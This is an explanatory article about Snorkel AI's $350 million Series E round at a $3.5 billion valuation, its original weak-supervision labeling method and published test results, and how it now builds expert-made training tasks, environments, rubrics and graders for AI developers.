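# Snorkel AI's $350 million funding round and the market for AI training data

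## What did Snorkel AI announce in September 2026?

Snorkel AI is an American company that supplies training data, the examples and tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from. Researchers from the Stanford AI Lab founded it in 2019. On 22 September 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, which is the price investors put on the whole company. The investment firms Insight Partners and S32 co-led the round, and Addition, an existing investor, also contributed significantly.

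Alex Ratner, Snorkel's co-founder and chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the company had that week passed an annualized revenue run rate of $375 million (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). This is the company's own figure, and it scales up revenue from a recent short period to twelve months. Snorkel first sold labeling software and switched to selling finished data in 2025. Its customers include AI developers (companies that train large general models), cloud computing companies, other businesses and the US federal government, according to a Chinese-language article that draws on Ratner's interview with Reuters (張, 2026, *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*).

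Besides the two leaders, Insight Partners and S32, the company's press release named six new investors: March Capital, Blumberg Capital, Allegis Capital, Frontline, Standard and Third Point Ventures. Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026), which summarizes the release, also lists seven existing shareholders that joined Addition in buying more: Greylock, Lightspeed, GV, Factory, Prosperity7, Walden Catalyst and Wells Fargo. GV is the startup fund of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Snorkel did not name either leader among its investors when it announced its 2021 and 2025 rounds, so newcomers seem to have negotiated the price. That makes the valuation somewhat more credible than one set by existing shareholders, who gain on paper when their shares go up.

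Most of the money will go into expansion. Snorkel plans to increase the capacity of what it calls its agentic data factory, a production system in which human experts and AI models make and check data together. (Agents are AI models that carry out work in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) It also plans to do more work for particular industries and large businesses, move into new subject areas and types of data, and fund open research, including grants for public tests of AI systems. Deutscher, citing Reuters, adds that Snorkel will hire engineers and invest in AI safety. None of these accounts breaks down the $350 million by use. Snorkel expects to make a profit this year, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. If it does, it will not need the new cash to cover losses.

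### What the $3.5 billion means

Startups usually raise money by selling shares in successive rounds. A small "seed" round comes first, then Series A, Series B and so on. Deutscher calls Snorkel's latest round a Series E, which makes it the fifth lettered round. The letter shows roughly how far along a company is, but it doesn't determine the round's size or price.

Nobody appraises the whole company in such a round. Investors agree on a price for one share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose a company has 90 shares, and an investor pays $10 for 10 new ones. At $1 a share, the company was worth $90 before the deal, and this is its pre-money valuation. Afterwards it has 100 shares and $10 more in the bank, so its post-money valuation is $100. The investor owns a tenth of it. In general:

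share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

where the post-money valuation equals the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

Snorkel's $3.5 billion valuation could in principle be post-money or pre-money. If it is post-money, investors bought 10% of the company (350 ÷ 3,500) and valued the existing business at $3.15 billion. If it is pre-money, they bought about 9.1% (350 ÷ 3,850) and valued the existing business at $3.5 billion, which makes the company now worth $3.85 billion on paper. The percentages are close, but the values of the existing business differ by $350 million.

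Reports of funding rounds often don't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. In a single August 2026 column, Axios (2026) gave a pre-money valuation for General Intuition, a post-money valuation for Starcloud, and just a "$1b valuation" for Fasset. Snorkel also didn't specify the type, writing only of "a valuation of $3.5B" in the opening sentence of its release, and Evertiq repeated the figure in the same form. 中财网 calls the $3.5 billion a post-money valuation (投后估值). Its report shares several details with 張's article, including revenue of about $20 million a year earlier, so both probably draw on the Reuters interview, but 張 does not specify the type of valuation. Post-money is therefore the better supported reading, though it rests on one secondary report, and 10% is the better estimate of the stake sold.

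Both percentages assume that Snorkel issued new shares for all of the $350 million. Some companies combine a funding round with a sale of existing shares by employees or early investors, and the company receives none of the money from that sale. In November 2025, for example, the payments company Ramp paired $300 million of new financing with an offer to buy shares from its employees (Axios, 2025). The accounts of Snorkel's round mention no such sale.

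A startup's valuation is also a less reliable measure than a listed company's market value, partly because it comes from one negotiated deal rather than daily trading. Investors in late rounds usually buy preferred shares, which let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares values every share equally, so it tends to overstate what the ordinary shares are worth. The coverage of Snorkel's round does not describe the rights attached to the new shares.

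### Earlier rounds

Greylock, a venture capital firm, led Snorkel's seed round together with GV in spring 2019 and then led its Series A on its own. The company has announced valuations for its last three rounds:

| Date | Round | Raised | Valuation | Led by | Total raised to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Series C | $85 million | $1 billion | BlackRock, Addition | $135 million |
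| May 2025 | Series D | $100 million | $1.3 billion | Addition | $237 million |
| September 2026 | Series E | $350 million | $3.5 billion | Insight Partners, S32 | about $587 million |

Snorkel AI (2021) gives the details of the 2021 round, and *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion* (Vanian, 2021) gives the total at that date. The 2025 figures come from Snorkel AI's release for that round. The last total is a simple sum and excludes an August 2025 investment by the consulting firm Accenture, which Snorkel AI's *Press & awards* lists without an amount.

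Snorkel's valuation rose only 30% in the almost four years between its 2021 round and its 2025 Series D. If the 2025 valuation of $1.3 billion included the new cash, investors valued the existing business at $1.2 billion, a fifth more than in 2021. The company's total funding grew by $102 million over those years, and $100 million of that came from the Series D, so it raised almost nothing between the two rounds.

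Snorkel AI's valuation grew about 2.7-fold in sixteen months. Existing shareholders probably gained a little less, because part of the increase is the cash that new investors paid in. If both valuations are post-money, the shareholders' gain should be measured from the $1.3 billion valuation after the Series D to the $3.15 billion valuation before the Series E. On that basis, the share price grew about 2.4-fold, before accounting for shares issued between the rounds to employees or Accenture.

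Snorkel's valuation jumped after the company changed its business. It announced the general availability of its finished-data service in the same release as the Series D, and 張 attributes most of the later revenue growth to that service. In 2025 Meta also bought 49% of Scale AI, a larger data supplier, and 張 reports that the deal sent Scale's other customers and investors looking for alternatives. Both may have raised Snorkel's valuation, but the size of the round doesn't show how much each contributed.

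### Labels, tasks and scores

The simplest training data is a set of examples, each with a correct answer called a label. Ratner gave Vanian the example of a financial firm that labels its documents with keywords so that a machine-learning system can find similar information in other documents. A training example might pair a contract's text with the label "loan agreement". After training on thousands of such pairs, a model can propose a label for an unlabeled contract. This is called supervised learning, and Snorkel's first product, a program called Snorkel Flow, reduced the work of producing the labels.

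Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to write labels for this, because the next word is already in the text. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Given the question "How much notice must a tenant give?", it may add three more questions, as if continuing a list on a website. Post-training is the further training that makes the model useful at tasks. For instance, a lawyer might write good answers to several hundred questions about leases, and the developer would train the model to answer in the same way.

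In reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training, the model gets a task without the answer. It makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model toward those that score well. For example, a model might try eight times to fix a calendar program that fails in leap years, and succeed twice. Training then slightly changes the model's internal numbers so that steps like those in the two successful attempts become more likely. The developer doesn't need to show the model a correct fix, but does need tasks of the right difficulty. If the model always or never solves a task, the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

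To repair a program, a model has to open files, change them and run the result. It does this in an environment, which is a simulated workplace. For the calendar task, the environment could be a copy of a programmer's computer that contains the faulty program and the usual tools, and resets to the same state before every attempt. Deutscher reports that Snorkel supplies such environments along with its datasets.

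The score comes from a grader. For the calendar program, the grader can be another short program that awards one point if the calendar program gives 29 February as the day after 28 February 2028, and zero otherwise. For much professional work, no program can determine whether the result is good, so the grader is a person or another AI model that follows written instructions.

Those instructions are usually a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an attempt. A rubric for a memo on whether a tenant may leave early could give four points for the correct notice period, three for citing the right clause of the lease, two for a warning about the deposit and one for plain language. A memo that gets everything right except the deposit would score eight out of ten. Real rubrics can run to several pages, according to Deutscher, and one for a programming task has to cover the security and speed of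 the code as well as whether it works. Someone who knows the field has to decide which criteria to include and how much each one counts. Snorkel pays experts to do this, including programmers, lawyers and doctors, and has tens of thousands of them in its network.

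## How did Snorkel's original method label data without hand-labeling?

Snorkel began in 2015 as a research project at the Stanford AI Lab. Alex Ratner, then a doctoral student, and his adviser Christopher Ré had seen that even the largest technology companies struggled to get enough hand-labeled training data. Radiologists could take months to label a set of X-rays, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020). Ré's group had already built DeepDive, a system that took logical rules from its users. For Snorkel, the researchers asked experts for rules that would label training data.

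Few machine-learning researchers then thought data was the interesting part of the work. From about 2016, members of Ré's lab, Hazy Research, gave talks arguing that models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress, according to the lab's own retrospective, *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI*.

Snorkel's original method is a form of weak supervision, training a model on labels inferred from many imperfect sources instead of labels written by hand. Experts write short rules called labeling functions, each of which either assigns a label to an unlabeled example or leaves it unlabeled. A statistical model estimates how accurate each function is and combines their outputs into one label per example. These labels are then used to train an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories.

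### Labeling functions

Suppose a company wants a spam filter. One labeling function could vote "spam" for any email that contains "wire transfer", and another could vote "not spam" for any email that contains "spreadsheet". Each abstains on all other emails. Snorkel AI's *How to Use Snorkel to Build AI Applications* (2021), which gives this example, adds that such rules will sometimes be wrong. For example, a function that votes "spam" for any email that names a prescription drug will mislabel emails from a customer that sells those drugs.

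Functions can be more elaborate than keyword searches. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes one for finding sentences that state that a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Other functions look up the pair in a medical database or return the output of an older, less reliable model.

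A rule can carry much more information than a single label. In Snorkel AI's *Putting Data First in ML Development* (2020), Ratner describes a bank's legal analyst who knows that a contract with "employment" in its title is an employment contract. A model could need thousands of labeled contracts to learn this from labels alone, but the analyst can write it as a labeling function in a line or two. If the bank changes its categories, the analyst can edit the function and run it again instead of relabeling the contracts by hand.

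### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Labeling functions often contradict each other. A simple majority vote would count inaccurate functions as much as accurate ones, so it makes sense to give the accurate ones more weight. But measuring accuracy normally requires correct labels, which the data doesn't have.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene worked on the same problem in 1979 for human observers with unknown error rates. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on Snorkel's method, notes that its basic model is equivalent to the one used for crowds of human labelers. The paper applies this model to a small number of user-written functions that each cover much of the dataset, and extends it to functions that depend on each other.

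The key is that accurate functions agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, provided that they make their mistakes independently. To see how this works, write +1 for a "spam" vote and −1 for a "not spam" vote, and write the true label in the same way. Assume for now that every function votes on every email and is equally accurate on spam and other mail. Multiplying a function's vote by the true label gives +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. Call the average of this product a. Then:

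accuracy = (1 + a) ÷ 2

A function that is always right has a = 1, and one that guesses at random has a = 0.

Without the true labels, nobody can calculate a directly. But anyone can multiply the votes of two functions, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The true label multiplied by itself is always 1, so the product of the two votes equals the product of "function i is right or wrong" and "function j is right or wrong". If the errors are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

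average of (vote i × vote j) = aᵢ × aⱼ

With three functions there are three such averages and three unknowns, so the equations have a solution. For function 1 it is:

a₁² = (a₁a₂ × a₁a₃) ÷ a₂a₃

Take three functions for the spam filter. The history function checks whether anyone at the company has ever replied to the sender, and is right 90% of the time. The keyword function looks for words about money and is right 70% of the time. The punctuation function looks for exclamation marks and is right 60% of the time. Their values of a are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, but the computer sees only how often they agree:

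| Pair of functions | Agree on | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| History and keyword | 66% of emails | 0.32 |
| History and punctuation | 58% | 0.16 |
| Keyword and punctuation | 54% | 0.08 |

For the history function, a² = 0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 0.64, so a is 0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives ±0.4 for the keyword function and ±0.2 for the punctuation function. Reversing all three signs would produce the same agreements, because three functions that are usually wrong agree with each other as often as three that are usually right to the same degree. The method therefore must assume that the functions are better than chance on average.

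Suppose the history function votes "spam" on an email and the other two vote "not spam". If the email is spam, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If it isn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. When spam and other mail are equally common, the probability that the email is spam is 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72, so the weighted vote labels it "spam" despite the two votes against. Over many emails, the weighted vote would be right 90% of the time and a majority vote about 83%.

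In this example, the weighted vote always matches the history function, which outweighs the other two combined. The other two still affect the label's confidence, which rises from 72% when both disagree with the history function to 97% when both agree with it.

These calculations assume exact averages. With 1,000 emails, chance would typically shift each average by about 0.03. If the smallest average came out as 0.05 instead of 0.08, the formula would give the history function an impossible accuracy of just over 100%. With 100,000 emails, the typical shift is about 0.003, so the method works best when unlabeled data is plentiful.

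Fu, Chen and colleagues published this triplet solution in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) and built it into a program called FlyingSquid, which estimated the accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier methods. The original Snorkel papers instead used maximum likelihood, in which the computer searches for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. Their model also lets functions abstain by giving each one a probability of voting.

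### Training the classifier

The combined label for the disputed email is "72% likely to be spam", and the classifier trains on that probability. During training, its penalty for a prediction is 72% of the penalty it would get if the email were spam, plus 28% of the penalty it would get if the email weren't. Uncertain labels therefore influence the classifier less than more certain ones.

The functions abstain on many examples, but a classifier trained on their labels can still label these because it learns from the rest of the text. In the chemical and disease task, Ratner and colleagues found that all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium, while the trained classifier correctly identified it as describing a harmful effect. A classifier can also work without information that the functions needed. For instance, functions could label old emails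 by their reply history, and the classifier could then judge new emails from their text alone.

In 2016 Ratner and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the classifier's error shrinks as unlabeled examples are added, at the same rate as it normally would with labeled ones. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples but no additional functions. The conditions are strict, because the statistical model has to describe the votes correctly, and the votes have to capture everything that the rest of an example reveals about its label. If that second condition held exactly, a classifier would have nothing to learn about examples on which every function abstains, like the magnesium sentence. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that each function votes on 30% to 50% of examples, but in two of the paper's three applications, all the functions together covered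 less than 30%. The theorem helps explain why the method can work, but it doesn't guarantee results in practice.

### When functions share errors

The estimates can be badly wrong if the functions' errors aren't independent. Suppose the company replaces the punctuation function with a second keyword function that always votes like the first. The average product of the two keyword functions' votes is now 1, and the average product of each one's votes with the history function's is 0.32. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for both keyword functions and 66% for the history function, when the true figures are 70% and 90%. The combined labels match the keyword functions' votes with 100% confidence and are wrong for 30% of emails.

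Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are always right and the other five are right half the time. The problem is realistic because people tend to write several variations of the same rule or draw on overlapping databases.

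The 2016 version let users declare which functions were related, for example because one usually corrects another's mistakes. Users found this difficult, so the 2017 version looks for correlated pairs in the votes themselves. The researchers tested it on 125 functions that different people had written for one task, many of them probably redundant. After accounting for the correlations it found, the model scored 56.6 out of 100, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's functions. But the search needs a threshold for which correlations to include, and in another task the results got worse when the model included too many.

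### Tests at Stanford and Google

Most of the tests use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds).

In 2016 Ratner and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: finding relations between people, organizations and other entities in news articles, links between genetic mutations and traits, and interactions between genes. The comparison system applied the same labeling functions in a fixed order and took the first vote, a setup that had often taken experts weeks to tune. Estimating each function's accuracy instead raised the F1 score by 2.34 points on average. On the news task, the score rose from 35.1 to 37.0, which would have won a 2014 competition. The functions contradicted each other on at most about 2% of examples, so the weighting had few conflicts to resolve.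 In a separate trial, a few bioinformatics researchers wrote functions for finding disease names and produced a training set in under eight hours. A classifier trained on it scored within 10 points of one trained on hand-labeled data.

The 2017 study covered six tasks. Ratner and colleagues trained the same classifier on equally weighted votes, on Snorkel's weighted votes and, for four of the tasks, on hand-written labels:

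| Task | Measure | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | F1 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain levels in patient records | F1 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | F1 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in news articles | F1 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal lung X-rays | AUC | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Opinions in tweets about the weather | Accuracy | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

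AUC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray above a normal one. Weighting improved scores in every task, by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Snorkel's labels worked almost as well as hand-written ones. For the X-rays, the researchers applied the functions to the radiologists' written reports and trained the classifier on the images. They still used small hand-labeled sets to develop the functions and tune the classifiers.

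The same paper reports a user study at a two-day workshop. Fourteen biomedical researchers, most with little or no experience with Snorkel, spent 2.5 hours writing functions for the task about married couples. Classifiers based on their functions had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for classifiers trained on simulated hand-labeling. The simulation used batches of labels from paid online workers, each representing seven hours of work at ten seconds per label. Individual participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7.

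This supports the claim that writing rules can be faster, but the 2.5 hours don't include the earlier teaching. The hand-labeled batches were also at a disadvantage. Each held about 2,500 labels, and only 8% of the pairs in the task were married couples, so a batch would have contained about 200 positive examples. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that typically needs far more.

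*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger test at Google, which adapted the system to the company's computers and used it to train three classifiers. Ratner and Braden Hancock, who co-founded Snorkel AI the following year, co-wrote the paper, so the test was not independent. For a classifier that detected a certain topic in online content, a developer wrote ten functions and ran them on 684,000 unlabeled examples. The classifier performed as well as one trained on about 80,000 hand-labeled examples. Another classifier detected a category of products that Google had recently widened, which had made many of its existing labels useless. Trained using eight functions and 6.5 million unlabeled examples, it performed as well as one trained on about 12,000 hand-labeled examples.

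The third classifier detected certain events in real time and combined 140 existing models and rules. It found 58% more events of interest than a classifier trained on data labeled as an event whenever any one of those sources flagged it. Google's engineers also used the sources' estimated accuracies to find ones they hadn't known were poor, and fixed or removed them.

The Google results are weaker evidence for the method itself because the developers still used hand-labeled examples when writing functions and tuning the classifier. They had 11,000 for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task. The product figure is more than the 12,000 labels the method supposedly replaced, although a classifier trained only on those 14,000 examples scored about 5% lower than Snorkel's.

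Second, most of the benefit came from labeling functions that drew on Google's internal models and databases. When Bach and colleagues removed those functions and kept only simple patterns, the classifiers did worse than ones trained on the hand-labeled development sets. Estimating the functions' accuracies, instead of weighting them equally, improved the F1 score by 7.7% for topic classification and 1.9% for product classification. The method worked well for Google because it could reuse knowledge it already had, but a company without such resources could expect smaller gains.

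### How much a few clean labels can do

By 2023, classifiers usually started from a trained language model and needed far fewer labeled examples. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether weak supervision was still worthwhile. They tested five ways of training the language model RoBERTa on weak labels, using eight English datasets with tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and finding names in text.

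Published weak supervision methods typically used clean labels, correct ones written by people, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues took those labels away, the trained models did no better than the weak labels. They then gave one of the best methods a few clean labels for choosing settings and compared it with RoBERTa trained directly on the same labels. Weak supervision did better with fewer than five examples per category, but direct training usually matched or beat it with 10 to 20. For finding names, direct training needed more examples to catch up, 50 clean sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

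A fairer use of weak supervision is to train on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards. This helped, and the simplest training method then did about as well as the sophisticated ones. But once there were 50 clean examples per category (or 500 sentences for finding names), adding the weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The paper also notes that weak supervision needs people who both know the subject and can program, who are harder to find and more expensive.

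These findings considerably weaken the case for Snorkel's original method, at least for ordinary text classification in English, but they are less damaging for rare categories. In Google's topic task, only 0.86% of examples were positive, so someone would have to label well over a thousand random examples to find ten positive ones. Even the 80,000 hand labels that Snorkel matched would have contained only about 700 positive examples. The study also doesn't show whether Snorkel's step of estimating accuracies from agreement is useful, because none of the five training methods included it.

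Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that weak supervision may do better in languages that lack strong pretrained models, and that most of the weak labels they tested came from simple rules. A large language model can also act as a labeling function, but they did not test this. *DALL* (2026) later combined labeling functions with large language models and with active learning, in which the computer picks the examples for a person to label.

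### Snorkel Flow

Snorkel AI publicly introduced Snorkel Flow, the commercial version of this research, in July 2020. Users of the original open-source program wrote labeling functions in code, but in Snorkel Flow they could also create them by filling in templates. The software combined the functions' votes, trained a classifier and showed where the classifier made mistakes, so that users could write new functions for those cases. The team then shifted its efforts away from the free version, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms.

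The buyers were mostly large organizations with many confidential documents and few experts available to label them. Early customers included several large US banks and government agencies. Ratner told Stanford HAI that banks used the software to extract information from legal documents with up to 99.1% accuracy, but cautioned that "no technology works everywhere". When Snorkel Flow became generally available in March 2022, Snorkel AI (2022) named the insurer Chubb and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center as customers. An executive at the cancer center said that one expert had labeled a few thousand pathology reports in days instead of weeks, with 95% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the published experiments because it is a customer's statement in a press release.

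Snorkel AI (2023) reported that its customer base tripled in 2022 but did not say how many customers it had. New customers included the bank BNY Mellon and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Greylock's *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, a profile by one of the company's investors, also lists as a customer the furniture retailer Wayfair, which used the software to tag products for its search engine.

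Snorkel kept maintaining its software after it began selling finished data. Snorkel AI's *User Guide v26.1* (March 2026) describes the software under a new name, the Snorkel AI Data Development Platform.

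## What does Snorkel sell now, and how is it made?

Snorkel now mainly sells finished data. A bank that used Snorkel Flow had to supply its own documents and experts, and it got labels and a classifier. With the newer service, which Snorkel calls data-as-a-service, an AI developer can order several hundred programming tasks that its model tends to fail. Snorkel finds programmers to make the tasks and delivers each one with a way to score attempts. According to the AI Engineer conference's directory, Snorkel also sells ready-made datasets and environments as the Snorkel Data Series and builds custom agents for businesses.

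### The change in 2025

On 29 May 2025, Snorkel announced the data service, which supplies material made by outside experts. It kept making software too, and on the same day announced Snorkel Evaluate, a new program that helps companies build tests and graders for their own AI systems.

Ratner gave the reasons in Snorkel AI's *Building the data development platform for specialized AI* (2025). The first chatbots had learned from the public internet and from crowds of nonspecialist labelers. Businesses would not deploy agents until they trusted the agents as much as human experts, and Ratner argued that public data could never make them that trustworthy, however good the underlying models became. Customers' own staff, who already used Snorkel's software, had some of the missing knowledge. Snorkel would recruit specialists itself to supply the rest.

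Ratner was blunter in April 2026, when Bronsdon (2026) interviewed him on the podcast Chain of Thought (*Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*). He said older data suppliers had built huge networks of people to label traffic lights or rate a chatbot's answers, and "that data is not valuable anymore".

Snorkel probably had commercial reasons too. Its valuation had grown slowly since 2021, and pretrained language models had probably reduced demand for labeling software.

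Ratner measures the 18-fold growth from the data service's launch, but it is unclear when that was. In May 2025, Snorkel called the service generally available and said that leading developers of language models were already using it. In September 2026, however, Ratner wrote that it had launched "nearly a year ago", and 張 puts the launch in September 2025. Ratner may be counting from when the service became the company's priority. On 19 September, Business Insider's *AI training unicorn Snorkel AI just laid off 13% of its workforce* (2025) reported that Snorkel had cut 31 of its 240 employees as it moved toward data-as-a-service, with software engineers most affected. Snorkel has not explained the difference in dates.

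### What is in a package

Ratner compares older training data to a multiple-choice exam, which needs only questions and an answer key. A full package from Snorkel now has a task, an environment, a rubric and a grader. It may also include a reference answer, an example of good work.

Some suppliers sell only environments, such as an imitation of the software that sales teams use to track customers. Ratner told Chain of Thought that these are not very useful on their own, because a good task depends on what the environment contains, and vice versa. Snorkel sells both tasks and environments, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

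The May 2025 post lists four kinds of data: coding, specialist knowledge, agent tasks that involve tools or conversations with users, and material that mixes text with images or video. Ratner said in the interview that Snorkel makes thousands of datasets and environments a week. He did not define a dataset, and a single task may count as one. He also said Snorkel works with nearly all major AI developers and with specialized companies such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Snorkel helped Harvey build a set of legal research tasks that could each take a person five to fifteen hours. The answers can run to several pages with citations.

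### How a task is made

Snorkel has not published a full account of how it makes data for its private customers. The steps described here come from its recruitment pages, Ratner's interview and Deutscher's report, and their exact order is partly inferred. The example of a shop with duplicate payments in its records is invented, as are its numbers.

Snorkel starts by looking for a skill that current models lack. Ratner said that most of Snorkel's data is valuable only if it exposes such a gap, and that customers sometimes pay only for data that does. Finding gaps takes experiments, because even experts often misjudge which tasks will be hard for a model. A model that wins programming contests may still fail at a routine repair job with messy files. Suppose an AI developer notices that its coding model writes new programs well but damages data when it repairs old ones, and orders 500 repair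 tasks.

An expert then designs a task. Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community*, its recruitment page for programmers, asks for realistic challenges in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. The challenges should require the model to reason through a problem instead of recognizing a familiar pattern. To fill the order for repair tasks, an engineer invents a shop whose program copies payments from a bank's daily files into a database. Whenever the program crashed and restarted, it copied some payments twice. The model has to remove the duplicates and fix the program.

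Some customers really did buy the same thing twice in one day, so deleting every payment that has the same customer, date and amount as another would remove real purchases. Only the reference numbers in the bank's files distinguish these purchases from duplicates.

The next part is the environment, which in this example is a copy of the shop's computer. It holds the faulty program, a month of bank files and a database with 10,000 payment records. Of those records, 140 are accidental duplicates and another 25 look like duplicates but are genuine repeat purchases. The engineer has to fit the environment to the task. Nobody could solve the problem without the bank files, but it would be too easy if the environment also included a list of past crashes and the affected payments.

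The engineer also has to supply a working solution and automatic tests for checking other solutions. For this task, the tests compare the repaired database with the bank's files, payment by payment. They then stop the repaired program halfway through a new file, restart it and compare again. The engineer can check the tests by running them on the untouched database, which they should reject, and on the engineer's own solution, which they should accept. For qualities that are harder to test, the engineer writes a short rubric, with two points for preserving the shop's other data and one for an accurate summary of the changes.

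Snorkel then needs to know how hard the task is. It tells programmers that an expert should be able to solve each task confidently, while the best coding agents should often fail. Suppose the developer's model passes the payments task's tests in two of ten attempts. The other eight attempts show the weakness that the developer wanted to fix: six delete genuine purchases, and two clean up the records but leave the fault in the program.

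The success rate also determines how useful the task is for reinforcement learning, which needs some attempts to score better than others. If the model succeeds 20% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds about 83% of the time. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, all eight fail in about 92% of cases, and most of the computing time produces nothing to learn from. Such a task may still be good for testing.

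Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 55%. Snorkel has not said how many attempts it makes or what success rate it aims for.

Other experts check that the task is correct and clear, and reviewers score models' attempts. In the illustration, two reviewers look at the two attempts that passed the tests. The first attempt removed only the duplicates, while the second emptied the database and refilled it from the bank's files, erasing the notes staff had attached to some payments. Under "preserving the shop's other data", one reviewer gives the second attempt two points because every payment is there, and the other gives it none because the notes are gone.

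Deutscher says such disagreements usually point to an inconsistency in the criteria, and Snorkel uses them to improve its rubrics. In this case the rubric didn't define "other data", so the engineer changes the criterion to "keeps all staff notes on the remaining payments". A program can check this, so the engineer moves it from the rubric to the tests. The engineer also adds a sentence to the instructions telling the model to leave everything else in the database unchanged. Otherwise, the model would fail the tests for breaking a rule it wasn't given. The task is now slightly different, so the model has to try it again.

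The finished package for the customer could look like this:

| Part | In the illustration |
|---|---|
| Task | Instructions to remove the duplicates, repair the program and leave everything else unchanged |
| Environment | A copy of the shop's computer with its program, bank files and database |
| Reference answer | The engineer's own repair |
| Rubric | A point for an accurate summary of the changes |
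| Grader | The test program, and a person or model that applies the rubric |

The AI Engineer conference's directory also lists execution harnesses and reward modules among Snorkel's deliverables. A harness typically starts the environment, passes the model's commands to it and records what happens. A reward module turns the result into a numerical score for training. Snorkel keeps its customer work private, and it has not published its prices, what share of tasks it rejects or whether customers get exclusive use of custom data.

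### What people do and what is automated

Experts design the scenarios and scoring criteria, while thousands of specialized AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网. Snorkel has not published a description of these models, so "thousands" could mean separately trained models or a few models given thousands of different instructions.

Automation would help with the payments task. A program can reset the database, run the model ten times and confirm that the reference answer passes. A language model can look for requirements that appear in the tests but not in the instructions, and it could write the 10,000 payment records. But somebody has to decide whether losing the staff notes counts as a failure, and that depends on how shops use them.

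Ratner told Chain of Thought that roughly 40–50% of the time spent creating a data point or environment goes to review and quality control, which he called "basically labeling". He did not say how much of the time is human work.

In Ratner's view, all training data will need both people and automation. 張, relaying his interview with Reuters, reports his prediction that people will be involved in 100% of the data that AI developers use for the foreseeable future. Ratner added that 100% of it will also need synthetic or automated methods to keep up with its growing complexity. (Synthetic data is data that a model generates.)

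He argued that synthetic data alone isn't enough because a model can't fill its own gaps. In the podcast he compared relying on it to asking a student who knows nothing about ancient Sumerian theology to write a curriculum and exam questions on it. He made an exception for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. He argued that relying on people alone doesn't work either, because they can't produce enough complex data at the required quality, and even the best experts can't always predict where a model will fail.

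The comparison with the student is least convincing where a computer can check the answers. When a model writes and runs a program, it can learn something new from the result without an expert's help. Somebody still has to choose worthwhile problems and write correct tests, but models may take over more of that work too. For example, once an engineer has thought of the trap with the repeat purchases, a model could probably write similar tasks about hotel bookings or library loans.

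*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, a June 2026 paper on Snorkel AI's research page, provides some evidence of how far this automation has got. Kang, Li and colleagues, including Snorkel's chief scientist, Frederic Sala, asked coding agents to select training data for a model that handles images and text. Within ten rounds the agents matched strong published selection methods, but the researchers found a persistent gap between the agents' ability to carry out experiments and their ability to do research. This supports Ratner's position to some extent, although selecting existing data is a different job from designing new tasks.

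Ratner's prediction would also be hard to disprove. If one expert wrote a rubric and a model generated 10,000 tasks to go with it, a person would still have been involved in all of them. Snorkel's costs depend more on how many hours of expert work each task takes, which the company has not published. 張 notes that Snorkel's expected profit this year depends on whether automation keeps production costs under control.

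### How much of weak supervision survives

Snorkel says it still uses its original technology. Ratner wrote in May 2025 that the data service uses the same "programmatic data development and labeling technology" as the company's software, and Snorkel's press release that day said the technology handles labeling and quality control. Neither text explains how, so readers can only compare the old method with what is known about the new process.

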